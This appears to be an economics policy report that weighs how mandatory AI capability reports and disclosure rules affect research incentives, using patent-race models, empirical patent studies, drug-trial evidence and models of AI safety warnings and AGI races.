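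The effect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that building the product takes 24 months on average with the old technology and four with the new one, which takes a firm 12 months on average to discover. (As in Kim and Poggi's model, success is equally likely at any moment, however long a firm has been trying. The shares of the prize below ignore running costs.)

With both firms searching, one of them makes the discovery after six months on average. If it hides the discovery, its rival keeps searching, and the discoverer wins 87.5% of the time. If it patents the discovery, the rival would have a one-in-seven chance of winning without a licence, so it will pay for one only if that leaves it no worse off. The discoverer's own chance of winning and the licence fee are then together worth six-sevenths of the prize, or 85.7%, slightly less than hiding would bring. But licensing also saves running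 costs by shortening the rest of the race from 3.5 months to two, so firms hide the discovery only when the prize is large, which in this example means more than 164 times a firm's monthly costs.

| What the discoverer does | Its expected share of the prize | Average length of the race |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the discovery | 87.5% | 9.5 months |
| Reports that it has the technology, but not how it works | 85.7% | 9.4 months |
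| Patents the technology and licenses it for a fee | 85.7% | 8 months |
| Publishes the method at once, for nothing | 50% | 12 months, because neither firm does the research |

The firm that hides its discovery gains a little, but the product arrives a month and a half later than it would if the firms shared the technology, which counts against the claim that secrecy is good for progress. Kim and Poggi attribute the delay both to the rival not getting the new technology and to its not knowing to change its plans. They conclude that very large prizes can slow innovation, and that governments should consider this when they decide how much market power a winner may have.

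The last row, however, is the critics' best argument. Kim and Poggi don't study forced publication without a fee, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose that both firms search for the new technology and that the law makes whoever finds it publish the method immediately. Each firm then has an even chance of winning. If one firm instead builds with the old technology while its rival searches, it has a one-in-three chance of finishing before the rival discovers anything. If the rival makes the discovery first, the firm gets the method free and again has an even chance. Its overall chance of winning is therefore two in three, so it stops searching. The rival reasons in the same way, so both build with the old technology and the race takes 12 months, which is longer than it took under secrecy.

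A capability report does little harm or good in this example. The discoverer loses less than two percentage points of the prize, so both firms still have good reason to do the research. The report speeds up the race by only about two days, because almost all the delay from secrecy comes from the rival not having the technology, which the report doesn't supply. The discoverer would lose more if the rival responded to the news by speeding up its own search, but the rival can't do that in this model because each firm's resources are fixed.

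In practice, several AI developers can sell similar models at once, and each goes on to build the next one. The loss from publishing a method would therefore usually be smaller than in the table, where developers compete for a single prize. Delaying publication would reduce the loss further. If the law in the example let the discoverer wait six months before publishing, the discoverer would finish the product and win within that time in about 70% of cases, and searching for the new technology would be worthwhile again.

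## The case that publication increases total research effort

The effort model included only one firm, which published its own results and read nobody else's. A mandate also binds the firm's rivals, so if four developers must publish, each gives away one set of results and receives three. Supporters of disclosure argue that a firm can use what it receives to avoid repeating finished work, to drop an approach that has already failed elsewhere, and to start its next project from the industry's best result instead of its own. This lowers the cost of research, so firms do more of it.

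### When cheaper research makes up for a shorter lead

In the model, a firm's chosen chance of success is *e*\* = (*mT* + *R*)/*c*, the value of success divided by the cost of research. Losing four months of its lead reduced this from 800/1,600, or 50%, to 600/1,600, or 37.5%. Now suppose that reading rivals' publications also reduces *c*, from $1,600 million to $1,200 million. Then

*e*\* = 600/1,200 = 0.5,

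and the firm tries exactly as hard as it did before the mandate. Effort falls only if the return shrinks by a larger proportion than the cost. In this example both shrink by a quarter. If *c* had fallen to $1,000 million, the firm would have aimed for a 60% chance of success.

"Effort" in this rule means the chance of success that a firm aims for, which can change differently from its research budget. With *c* at $1,200 million, a 50% chance costs the firm $150 million instead of $200 million, and its expected profit falls from $200 million to $150 million. So a firm could have good reason to oppose a mandate even if it didn't slow the firm's progress.

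A saving of a quarter is probably generous. Aoki and Spiegel cite a 1981 estimate by Edwin Mansfield and colleagues that imitating a technology costs, on average, 65% as much as inventing it. That is a saving of about a third, but only on technologies the firm copies, so the saving across everything it works on would be smaller.

It would also be uneven, because a leading firm has less to learn from its rivals than they have to learn from it. If the leader's return fell by a quarter but its costs fell by only 5%, it would aim for a 39% chance of success, only slightly higher than if it had learned nothing. Whether total effort rises would then depend on how much its rivals increase their effort.

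### Research that proceeds in steps

In *Novelty and Disclosure in Patent Law*, Scotchmer and Green (1990) considered this problem for cumulative innovation, in which each advance builds on earlier ones. They focused on the novelty requirement, which sets how large an advance must be to earn a patent.

Suppose a new product takes two steps. If the first step can be patented, a firm that completes it can file for a patent, and a rival that reads the patent can go straight to the second. If only the finished product qualifies, the first step stays secret and every firm has to work it out separately. A weak requirement for patentability therefore spreads more technical information between firms. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, wrote that patent law requires disclosure "for the same reason that innovators dislike it". The information helps rivals catch up with whoever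 took the first step, which makes the research look less profitable to firms deciding whether to begin it.

Scotchmer and Green found that the balance depends partly on who gets the patent when two firms have applications pending on the same technology. The United States then gave the patent to the first firm to invent, so a firm could keep its first step secret and still claim priority if a rival filed. Most other countries gave the patent to the first firm to file, so a firm that kept its work secret risked losing the patent to a rival. Aoki and Spiegel (2009), in *Pre-grant patent publication and cumulative innovation*, report that the earlier paper shows firms have stronger incentives under the first-to-file rule both to apply for patents and to do research. Disclosure and research effort can therefore rise together, at least when the discloser gets a patent.

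A law on capability reports also needs something like a novelty requirement. Requiring developers to report every gain of a few points on a standard test would keep their rivals much better informed than requiring reports only when a model crosses a danger threshold. But developers would also have each gain to themselves for less time.

Aoki and Spiegel's model has two firms, one of which, the leader, already has useful intermediate knowledge. Publication gives its rival part of this knowledge, which lowers the rival's research costs. Each firm then chooses its chance of success, much as in the effort model. If patents are strong and an advance is worth less to a firm when its rival also has it, publication causes the leader to do less research and the rival to do more. If costs also take the same form as in the effort model, the rival's increase outweighs the leader's cut, and the new technology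 becomes more likely to reach the market.

An AI developer would get no patent for its report, but the equations also work when the chance of an enforceable patent is zero. Suppose a firm earns $800 million if only it succeeds, $300 million if its rival also succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The leader's *c* is $1,600 million, and the rival's is 50% higher without publication but only 10% higher with it.

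| | Without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's chance of success | 42% | 39% |
| Rival's chance of success | 25% | 34% |
| Chance that at least one firm succeeds | 56% | 60% |
| Total research spending | $216 million | $227 million |
| Leader's expected profit minus its rival's | $71 million | $20 million |

Total effort rises even though the leader learns nothing in return and has no patent. Some of the extra research is duplication, since the chance that both firms succeed rises from 10% to 13%. *Protecting Intermediate Innovations When Ideas Are Scarce* (2026) similarly argues that patenting an intermediate result can draw competitors into wasteful duplicate work on the final product.

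The bottom row is the more serious problem for supporters of disclosure. The table starts after one firm has got ahead, and publication cuts the reward for getting ahead by almost three-quarters. Aoki and Spiegel also find in their own model that publication weakens the incentive to build up early knowledge. Firms might therefore produce fewer early results, even though they would do more with each one.

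### What patent libraries added

The benefit to later inventors is easier to measure than the harm to early ones, and the best evidence for it comes from public libraries. Before the internet, American inventors who wanted to read full patents and search them properly had to visit the patent office's headquarters near Washington or one of a few patent libraries. From 1975 to 1997 the patent office expanded this network to every state, usually by supplying the documents to an existing library. Patent rights were the same across the country, so a new patent library changed only how easily people nearby could read what others had disclosed.

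In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) counted patents within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries, from five years before each opening to five years after. They compared these areas with the areas around similar libraries that held other government documents. In their preferred estimate, patenting near a new patent library rose by 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 residents. Estimates using other comparison groups ranged from 8% to 20%. Beyond 15 miles, the effect was smaller and statistically insignificant. The extra patents were later cited about as often as other patents, so they don't seem to have been trivial.

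Furman and colleagues think the libraries helped inventors most by giving them technical content, though they may also have helped in other ways, such as showing which ideas other people had already claimed. The increase was largest in chemistry, where a patent often prints the exact structure of a molecule. In a survey they cite, inventors said that reading patents saved them an average of 25 hours in chemistry but only three in electrical engineering. More than half of the increase came from patents containing words that were new to the area but already used by inventors elsewhere. Patents containing words new to the whole country didn't increase, so the libraries seem to have spread existing ideas rather than produced radically new ones.

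In a brief for the Cato Institute, the same economists add that libraries had no such effect if they opened after the internet made patents easy to search. This is what one would expect if the earlier effect came from access to the documents.

Furman and colleagues also describe a case in which a company saved a failing project by reading a rival's patent. Pfizer began looking for a better antibiotic of the same type as erythromycin in 1974. By 1980 it had tested more than 2,000 compounds and run eight human trials without much progress, and it was about to give up. Its chemists then came across a patent from Pliva, a Yugoslav company, for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Within six months of the patent's publication, Pfizer had applied for a patent on a modified version, which became the best-selling drug Zithromax. Pliva also benefited, because its patent allowed it to negotiate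 a license with Pfizer.

### What wartime secrecy held back

The opposite experiment took place during the Second World War. From July 1940 the US patent office could issue secrecy orders for inventions whose publication might harm national defense. It issued more than 11,000, covering roughly one application in 25, and lifted nearly all of the remaining ones on November 30, 1945. An order could therefore silence an inventor for five years if the application dated from 1940, but for only a few months if it dated from mid-1945.

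Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, and looked at how the gap in citations changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would be misleading because officials chose important inventions to keep secret. For companies without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940, which were kept secret for longer. Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions with suppliers.

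The difference was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded, which Gross interprets as a lost generation of follow-on work. Secrecy seems to have hurt products as well. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in DuPont's product catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946.

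But besides stopping publication, the orders held up the patent itself and could prevent a company from selling its invention. Companies that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960. They probably moved because they couldn't profit from their work, so the shift is weak evidence of how they would have behaved if they could sell a product while keeping its design secret. The citation results are more relevant to disclosure, but later inventors may have lacked a product to examine as well as a document to read.

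### Less duplicated work

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) used the AIPA to test the claim about duplication directly in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*. They measured how often patent examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. If inventors read newly published applications and avoid repeating them, these objections should become rarer.

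Lück and colleagues found that duplicated patent claims fell after the US early-publication rule took effect on November 29, 2000. They compared patents filed in the month before that date with those filed in the month after, and American patents with European patents on the same inventions. They also compared inventions filed only in the US with those also filed abroad, where publication after 18 months was already normal. Across the three comparisons, duplicated claims fell by between 2.9% and 14.3%. They detected no difference for comparable inventions whose owners had opted out of early publication. Hegde and colleagues, in a summary for the research network CEPR, likewise report that very similar patents overlapped less after the change.

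Examiners could raise fewer objections without any fall in duplicated research. Two laboratories could do the same research as before while their lawyers, having read the published applications, wrote narrower claims. Lück and colleagues accept that in this case the law would have saved mostly paperwork. They consider a saving of 5% to 10% of research spending as an upper limit and say the true figure is surely lower. In the effort model, a 10% fall in *c* would offset a 10% fall in the value of success, which is $80 million, or 1.6 months of a ten-month lead. If a mandate took four months off the lead, effort would fall unless there were savings from other sources.

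### The missing half of the evidence

These studies give good evidence that disclosure helps the people who read it, but much weaker evidence about whether people would still do the work that leads to the first discovery. The library study is convincing because it examines local changes in access, but those changes were too local to test the effect on discoverers. A new patent library in one city hardly changed the prospects of an inventor a thousand miles away whose patents were now easier to read there, so that inventor had no reason to work less. A national mandate would affect every inventor at once, and Furman and colleagues warn that policies to widen access might also reduce the incentive to do research.

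Lück and colleagues saw no drop in research spending or patenting after the AIPA, though they didn't design their study to test for one. They found that about 85% of applicants who sought protection only in the United States didn't opt out of early publication, even though they could have done so at no extra cost. A few companies rushed to avoid the rule. Nintendo filed 33 applications in the two months around the change, 29 of them on the day before it took effect. Most inventors seem not to have minded earlier publication much, but they were getting at least the chance of a patent in return.

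### Building on a score

Pfizer's chemists could build on Pliva's patent because it disclosed the molecule. A capability report from Pliva would have disclosed only that a company in Yugoslavia had a stronger antibiotic. That might have persuaded Pfizer to keep the project open, but it wouldn't have made the project any cheaper, because the chemists would still have had to test one compound after another.

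An AI laboratory would be in much the same position. Suppose that its model completes 50% of a set of long programming tasks, and a rival reports a model that completes 80%. The laboratory learns that 80% is possible, but not whether the improvement came from better data, longer training or a new design, so it has the same ideas to try as before. It also has little reason to avoid repeating its rival's work, because it can't use the rival's model as its own and no patent stops it from building a similar one.

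Capability reports also reveal little about failed research. A developer that spends $50 million on a training technique that doesn't work will probably not release the resulting model, so the American state laws won't require it to publish anything about the model. Its rivals could learn from the failure only if the developer disclosed the method it had tried.

Rivals might save some money on testing. A system card often describes how the developer checked for a dangerous capability, and another laboratory can copy a good test instead of designing its own. Published scores can also show which kinds of task current models still do poorly. But measuring a model is usually a small part of the cost of improving it.

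In the effort model, if a public capability report shortened a developer's lead by one month, rivals' reports would have to cut that developer's research costs by 6.25% to keep its effort unchanged. Savings on testing alone are unlikely to be that large. A published training recipe could easily save a rival more than 6%, but the developer that published it would also lose much more than a month of its lead.

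## The case that a capability report mainly changes what rivals do

On this third view of disclosure, a capability report affects research mostly by prompting rivals to change their plans, because it gives them so little to copy. Managers who learn that a better model is possible, and that they are behind, might bring forward their next training run to catch up. Or they might decide that they have lost the race and move their researchers to another product.

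Kim and Poggi's model leaves out rivals' choice of how hard to work. When rivals can make that choice, a report might raise or lower total research effort, depending on who reads it.

### Catching up or giving up

Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies news of progress that doesn't reveal the method. Two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and the first to make both takes the whole prize. Each firm chooses how much effort to make at every moment. A firm can prove it has made its first breakthrough without showing how, much as SpaceX shows what its rockets can do by launching them in public.

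In the first case, each firm always knows how far the other has got. The table shows a firm's effort in one example calculated from Kocourek's equations, with effort at the start of the race set to 100.

| | Its rival has made no breakthrough | Its rival has made one breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has made no breakthrough | 100 | 71 |
| The firm has made one breakthrough | 133 | 198 |

A firm that is still looking for its first breakthrough cuts its effort by 29% when its rival makes one. Success is now worth less to the firm because it would only draw level. A firm that already has its first breakthrough responds by working almost 50% harder, because its rival could now win at any moment and the firm has more to gain by finishing first. The same announcement could therefore slow one competitor and speed up another.

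If firms can keep their progress secret, they announce a breakthrough only when they expect the rival to be behind and to stay behind. Kocourek finds that they announce at once when research is slow and expensive, and never when research is easy enough for the rival to catch up soon, as in the table's example. Once one firm has announced, the other always keeps quiet. Firms earn more when they can choose what to reveal than when they must reveal everything, but the difference is at most about 1% of their expected profit. Kocourek doesn't calculate how soon the public gets the invention.

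His race also ends when somebody wins the patent, whereas AI developers keep releasing models and earn money while they are ahead. He cites earlier work by the economist Johannes Hörner, who found that in a race without a finishing line, competition isn't always fiercest when the firms are level. So it is uncertain how strongly AI developers would react to learning that they were level.

Companies have long tried to discourage competitors by announcing products early. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% of which came out at least six months after the announcement. In Gill's model, a leading firm that discloses a promising result shows that it is committed to the project, and its rival may quit. The leader often keeps its very best results secret, but only because disclosing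 them would help the rival's research too much. When disclosure passes on very little knowledge, the leader discloses its best results too. A capability report passes on very little, so some of the test scores that AI developers publish voluntarily may be meant to scare off smaller competitors.

### Strong and weak rivals in drug research

Drug development offers the best evidence on how companies react to such news, because a company that announces a clinical trial reveals that a drug has reached human testing but little about how to make it. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) used data on individual trials to measure how much companies invested in a therapeutic area after a competitor disclosed the start of an early-phase trial there. Companies invested less in the area if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. The size of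 the reaction also depended on the company's own strength and on how relevant the competitor's trial was to its work.

If AI developers behaved the same way, a report from the leading laboratory would discourage weaker companies, while a surprisingly good result from a small laboratory would spur the others on. Since the American state laws apply mainly to very large companies, most reports would come from strong rivals. But two differences make the comparison uncertain. The drug companies disclosed these trials voluntarily, perhaps mostly when they expected disclosure to deter competitors. A drug company that falls behind also risks its rival patenting the treatment, while an AI laboratory that falls behind can usually still build and sell a similar model.

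Lou, Otto and Wang found that drug companies were less likely to disclose their own trial results when competitors had disclosed more results from closely related trials, especially where many trials were competing. This resembles Kocourek's prediction for the second firm in a race. A mandate would prevent firms from reading a rival's disclosure and then withholding their own.

### Ding's model of a safety warning

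AI developers sometimes announce a dangerous capability so that others can prepare for it. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) asks what happens when competitors also read these warnings.

In his model, Laboratory A has tested its newest system. Only A knows whether the tests proved that the system has a dangerous capability, and whether its research has reached an important milestone. If the tests proved a danger, A can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. It proves that the danger is real but doesn't reveal whether A has reached the milestone. Laboratory B sees whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its research.

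A warning changes two of B's beliefs, with opposite effects on its incentive to accelerate. B now knows that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier, since both laboratories would suffer from an accident. But advanced projects produce dangerous results more often, so B also thinks it more likely that A has reached the milestone, which makes catching up more valuable. In Ding's numerical example, accelerating lowers B's payoff by 3 units, or by 6 if the danger is real, and adds 10 units only if A is advanced. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that A is advanced.

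Of the laboratories that find a danger, 70% are advanced. B would always accelerate if it could assume that warnings came from a random selection of these laboratories, but laboratories choose whether to publish. If B pursues them, advanced laboratories lose 3 units and the others lose 1, because advanced laboratories have a more valuable lead to protect. Any laboratory that publishes gains 4 units, partly because defenders make an accident less likely and partly because it receives an outside reward. It also loses between 0 and 12 units preparing the warning, so a laboratory publishes only if this loss is fairly small.

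In the stable outcome, B accelerates after 60.6% of warnings, and 18% of advanced laboratories publish, compared with 28% of the others. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so B is indifferent between accelerating and waiting. If B never accelerated, a third of each type of laboratory would publish, 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, and B would want to accelerate. If B always accelerated, only 8% of advanced laboratories would publish, compared with 25% of the others. Advanced laboratories would then account for just 44% of warnings, and accelerating wouldn't be worthwhile.

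Ding then lets A send its findings to defenders in confidence. This reaches fewer of them, so A gains 3.75 units instead of 4. An advanced laboratory would rather lose a quarter of a unit than run more than a one-in-twelve risk of losing 3. If B accelerated after more than one public warning in twelve, every advanced laboratory would therefore report in confidence. Only less advanced laboratories would then issue public warnings, and B would have no reason to react to them. So the rate of pursuit settles at one in twelve, or 8.3%. Only about a third of the advanced laboratories that report use the confidential channel, but because they all could, B does not react to most public warnings.

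Rewarding laboratories for public warnings makes B more likely to accelerate. If there is no confidential channel and the gain from publishing rises from 4 units to 7, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others publish, and B then accelerates every time. With smaller increases, B accelerates more often, while the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60%. An official who checked only the number of warnings and the type of laboratory issuing them would think the policy was working well.

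### Why a compulsory report triggers more pursuit

Under a mandate, A can't stay silent to protect its lead. Every dangerous result becomes public, and B knows that 70% of them come from advanced laboratories, which is above its 60% threshold. B therefore accelerates after every report, compared with 60.6% of the time when A chose to publish the same evidence, because B no longer has any reason to think that the most advanced laboratories are keeping quiet.

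The table applies Ding's example to 10,000 evaluations, 2,000 of which find a danger. The voluntary rows repeat his results, and the compulsory rows follow from the same equations.

| Rule | Reports | Times B accelerates | Change in the risk of an accident, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, public only | 424 | 257 | −0.02 |
| Voluntary, public or confidential | 633, of which 144 confidential | 41 | −0.16 |
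| Compulsory and public | 2,000 | 2,000 | +0.20 |
| Compulsory and public, also showing whether A is advanced | 2,000 | 1,400 | −0.04 |
| Compulsory and confidential, with no leaks | 2,000 | 0 | −0.40 |

The compulsory public rule produces almost five times as many warnings as the voluntary one, and each warning helps defenders. The rule still makes an accident more likely overall, because Ding assumes that public warnings reduce the risk by 3 percentage points where there is a danger and that acceleration raises it by 4. These figures are invented, and if the defenders' work reduced the risk by 5 points, the rule would make everyone safer.

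The fourth row is closer to a real capability report. Ding studies warnings that contain no test scores, so B has to guess how far A has got. B would learn much more from a system card. It would then ignore the reports from the 600 less advanced laboratories and accelerate only after the other 1,400. If a law will make dangerous results public anyway, a more informative report may cause less racing than a vague one.

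The jump to certain pursuit also depends on B being a single competitor with one clear threshold. If only 55% of the laboratories with dangerous results were advanced, B wouldn't react to a compulsory report. With many rivals, each with its own costs, the number that accelerated would rise gradually as the news became more alarming. A mandate could also change which tests laboratories run, since a developer that must publish a dangerous result may prefer not to look for one.

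Ding notes that if B can't hope to catch up, news of A's progress would instead make B less willing to invest, and an advanced laboratory would have a reason to publicize its lead, as in Kocourek's model. Both cases probably exist in AI. The leading developers seem close enough to try to catch up with one another, while a company with a tenth of their computing power might respond to a capability report by specializing in something else.

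The model covers only half of the question about the incentive to innovate. It begins after A has made its advance, so it can't be used to tell whether A would have done less research if it had expected B to pursue it. The effort model suggests a fairly small reduction if pursuit shortens A's lead by only one month. B meanwhile does more research, at least for a while. But if B only moves a training run from June to March and then runs out of money three months earlier, the industry will have done the same amount of research sooner.

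Ding still suggests that laboratories should have to give records of their evaluations, in confidence, to an oversight body or outside evaluator, partly so that it can find out which results they aren't publishing.

### One rule for unequal firms

A mandate can also backfire when firms have to report their failures. In *Information disclosure in preemption races*, Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025) consider several firms deciding whether to invest in the same risky project, such as an expensive training run with an untried design. Only the first to invest can earn anything, and only if the project works. While they wait, each firm may privately learn that it won't work.

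Identical firms earn the same profit however much of this bad news they share. Suppose that a project has an even chance of working, costs $60 million and earns $100 million if it works. A firm breaks even if it invests when it is 60% confident that the project will work. If firms share their failures, they become confident sooner when none are reported, but they then invest earlier to beat one another, until none of them expects a profit. Two-thirds of the bad projects go ahead regardless of how much the firms disclose.

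When firms disclose unequal amounts, only the more secretive one makes a profit. It learns of its rival's failures while hiding some of its own, so the rival is less sure of the project and slower to invest. The secretive firm can therefore wait and check a little longer. In the same two-firm example, if one firm discloses none of its failures and the other discloses half, their combined expected profit is $3.3 million. A rule that raises both rates by 50 percentage points, so that one firm discloses half and the other all, cuts this to $2.7 million. The rival now knows more and might invest sooner, so the secretive firm has to invest earlier and with less information.

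The result changes if the runner-up also earns a good return, because the firms then have less reason to rush. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that equal increases in disclosure can then be beneficial, and they recommend that governments address winner-take-all competition before promoting transparency. AI is probably closer to this case, since runners-up can still sell their models. The calculation also counts only the firms' profits. A government might accept the firms losing half a million dollars if customers got a working product sooner.

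*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024) examines a 2007 US law that made drug companies disclose the detailed designs and results of clinical trials, including failed trials. Companies then suspended more projects and started fewer, mainly because they learned from other companies' failures. Some of the missing projects would presumably have failed anyway, so the drop in new projects probably overstates any loss of innovation. AI capability reports would have less of this effect because they contain so little about what didn't work.

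### Two AI announcements in 2026

Ding's first example of a warning that might have started a pursuit came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and began Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a program that gives trusted cybersecurity workers access to its models.

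This is weak evidence of pursuit, because OpenAI's program had been running since February and giving defenders more access isn't the same as speeding up research. Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Anthropic also published a summary of the model's test results, so even if OpenAI had clearly reacted, nobody could tell whether the warning or the scores prompted it.

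The second, more revealing example involves the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. One asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down by predicting infinite speeds. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard rumors on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the seven problems. OpenAI launched its own attempt the same day. By September 5, about 88 hours after the first AI agents started work, the agents had proved that the equations can break down. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once.

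In this case OpenAI, a leading laboratory, committed a large amount of computing power within hours of hearing about somebody else's progress. By its own account, it knew nothing about how the others had done it. Ding describes an effort aimed at Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI began with all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only after they had solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The company seems to have started because of the rumor, but it used its own results to decide where to concentrate.

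But OpenAI gives a second reason for starting. Since August 28 it had been training a new model that was performing far better than earlier ones, especially in mathematics. The company would probably have tried this model on famous problems before long. Running an existing model for four days is also a much smaller commitment than starting a training run early.

The people behind the rumor, mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, dispute OpenAI's account of how much it knew. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that word of their method had reached OpenAI before it sent the decisive prompt. OpenAI denied this and says that none of its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. If Buckmaster is right, the episode is partly a case of a leaked method and is weaker evidence of how a laboratory reacts to news of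 a result alone.

The rumor was also wrong, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. An accurate public report might have caused less excitement. Researchers talk even when no report is required, and a laboratory that hears an exaggerated story may race harder than one that reads the facts. Critics of mandatory reports tend to leave this out, comparing the reports with a world in which rivals know nothing.

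Neither episode shows what the laboratory would have done without the news. Ding proposes to find out by comparing the date of a rival's response with the computing and release schedules the rival had already set. A government office could ask developers for those schedules, but outside researchers mostly have to guess at them.

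## The case that a weaker incentive would be a benefit

This report has so far treated lost research effort as a drawback of disclosure. Some people, including executives at the leading laboratories, think AI developers are improving their systems too quickly. If they are right, a rule that made progress less profitable might do good by weakening the incentive to innovate.

A firm can do too much research if part of its reward comes at its rivals' expense or if other people bear part of the risk. Economists usually presume the opposite, that firms do too little research because others share the benefits.

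### Why firms may race too fast

Suppose two equally matched developers are competing for a contract that will bring $1 billion in profit to whichever finishes its model first. Either can spend an extra $100 million to finish three months sooner. If only one does so, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, which raises its expected profit from the contract by $200 million and lowers its rival's by the same amount. The rival therefore spends the money too, and both are back at 50%. Together they have spent $200 million, which was worthwhile only if customers value having the model three months earlier at more than that. If disclosure reduced the profit from the contract to $400 million, the extra spending would raise a developer's expected profit by only $80 million, so neither would spend the $100 million.

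*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and AGI could cause a catastrophe that harms everyone. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

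Once the number of firms passes a critical level, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI has become negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe whoever builds it, and a firm values a safe win at $100 billion and a catastrophe at minus $150 billion. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose $25 billion by building AGI, so it wouldn't build it. If a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm would expect to lose $75 billion by staying out, but only $50 billion by joining with an even chance of winning. Each firm would stay out if it could be sure the other would too.

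In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend some of those resources on safety. The model therefore doesn't imply that governments should simply make developers poorer. If a reporting law reduced the income of a few leading laboratories, they might cut their safety teams as well as their training runs.

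*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release a model rather than how much research they do. An example with two firms and two periods illustrates the mechanism. Each firm has a model with a 10% chance of being unsafe, and because the firms used similar techniques, either both models are safe or neither is. A firm can release its model now or spend the first period on tests that are certain to find any danger. Safe models earn the industry $1 billion per period, and an unsafe release costs it $10 billion in liability. Releasing now therefore loses an average of $100 million in the first period.

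Each firm expects to earn $450 million if both wait and $400 million if both release now. Their choice depends on how much of the market a firm would keep in the second period if it alone released early.

| Share an early firm keeps | Profit from releasing now while the rival waits | Profit from waiting while the rival releases now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $530 million | $270 million | Both release now |
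| 60% | $440 million | $360 million | Both wait, or both release now because each expects the other to |
| 55% | $395 million | $405 million | Both wait |

In the top row, both firms lose money by rushing, and the public bears a 10% risk of an accident that testing would have prevented. Making firms pay for the harm they cause doesn't solve this, since the $10 billion could already be the right amount. Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the advantage of being first. A law that made developers publish their methods would probably do that, but it would also make their models more alike, which makes a rush more likely in the same theory. A capability report would do little to reduce the advantage of being first or to make models more alike.

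### What a slowdown would cost

Choi and colleagues find that even in this theory, firms may release too late when tests reveal little, because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes.

Delay also postpones the benefits of better models. Suppose a new generation of AI would bring $1 trillion a year in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $50 trillion. A six-month delay would then cost $500 billion, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. The delay might do that if developers spent the six months on safety, but a delay caused by lower profits gives them no particular reason to.

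A foreign laboratory outside the mandate could learn from American capability reports while keeping its own advances secret. If the American laboratories slowed down, it might also take the lead, perhaps with weaker safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gives forgone benefits and the danger of authoritarian states building powerful AI first as reasons not to pause development. He still wants developers to slow down, and proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

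In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he thinks it should resume research as slowly as it could without losing to China.

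Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety needs, but both think the foreign lead limits what one country can do alone. The same limit applies to a domestic reporting law. Such a law would also be a poor way to slow AI down, because it would reduce the return on harmless advances as well as dangerous ones.

### A slower race can also be a closer one

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness can change both how fast AI progresses and how close the leading developers are to one another. He thought that sharing code and scientific results would probably speed up progress, although it could also make private research less profitable. Faster progress might be good for people alive today, some of whom would otherwise die before seeing the benefits. But for someone who gives equal weight to all future generations,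 developing advanced AI safely matters much more than developing it a few years sooner.

The closeness of the race matters because safety work takes time. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test its system, or accept a safeguard that makes the system less useful, and still be first, but in a close race a rival will overtake it. Bostrom therefore worried about openness about code, science and possibly capabilities, but favored openness about safety techniques and developers' goals.

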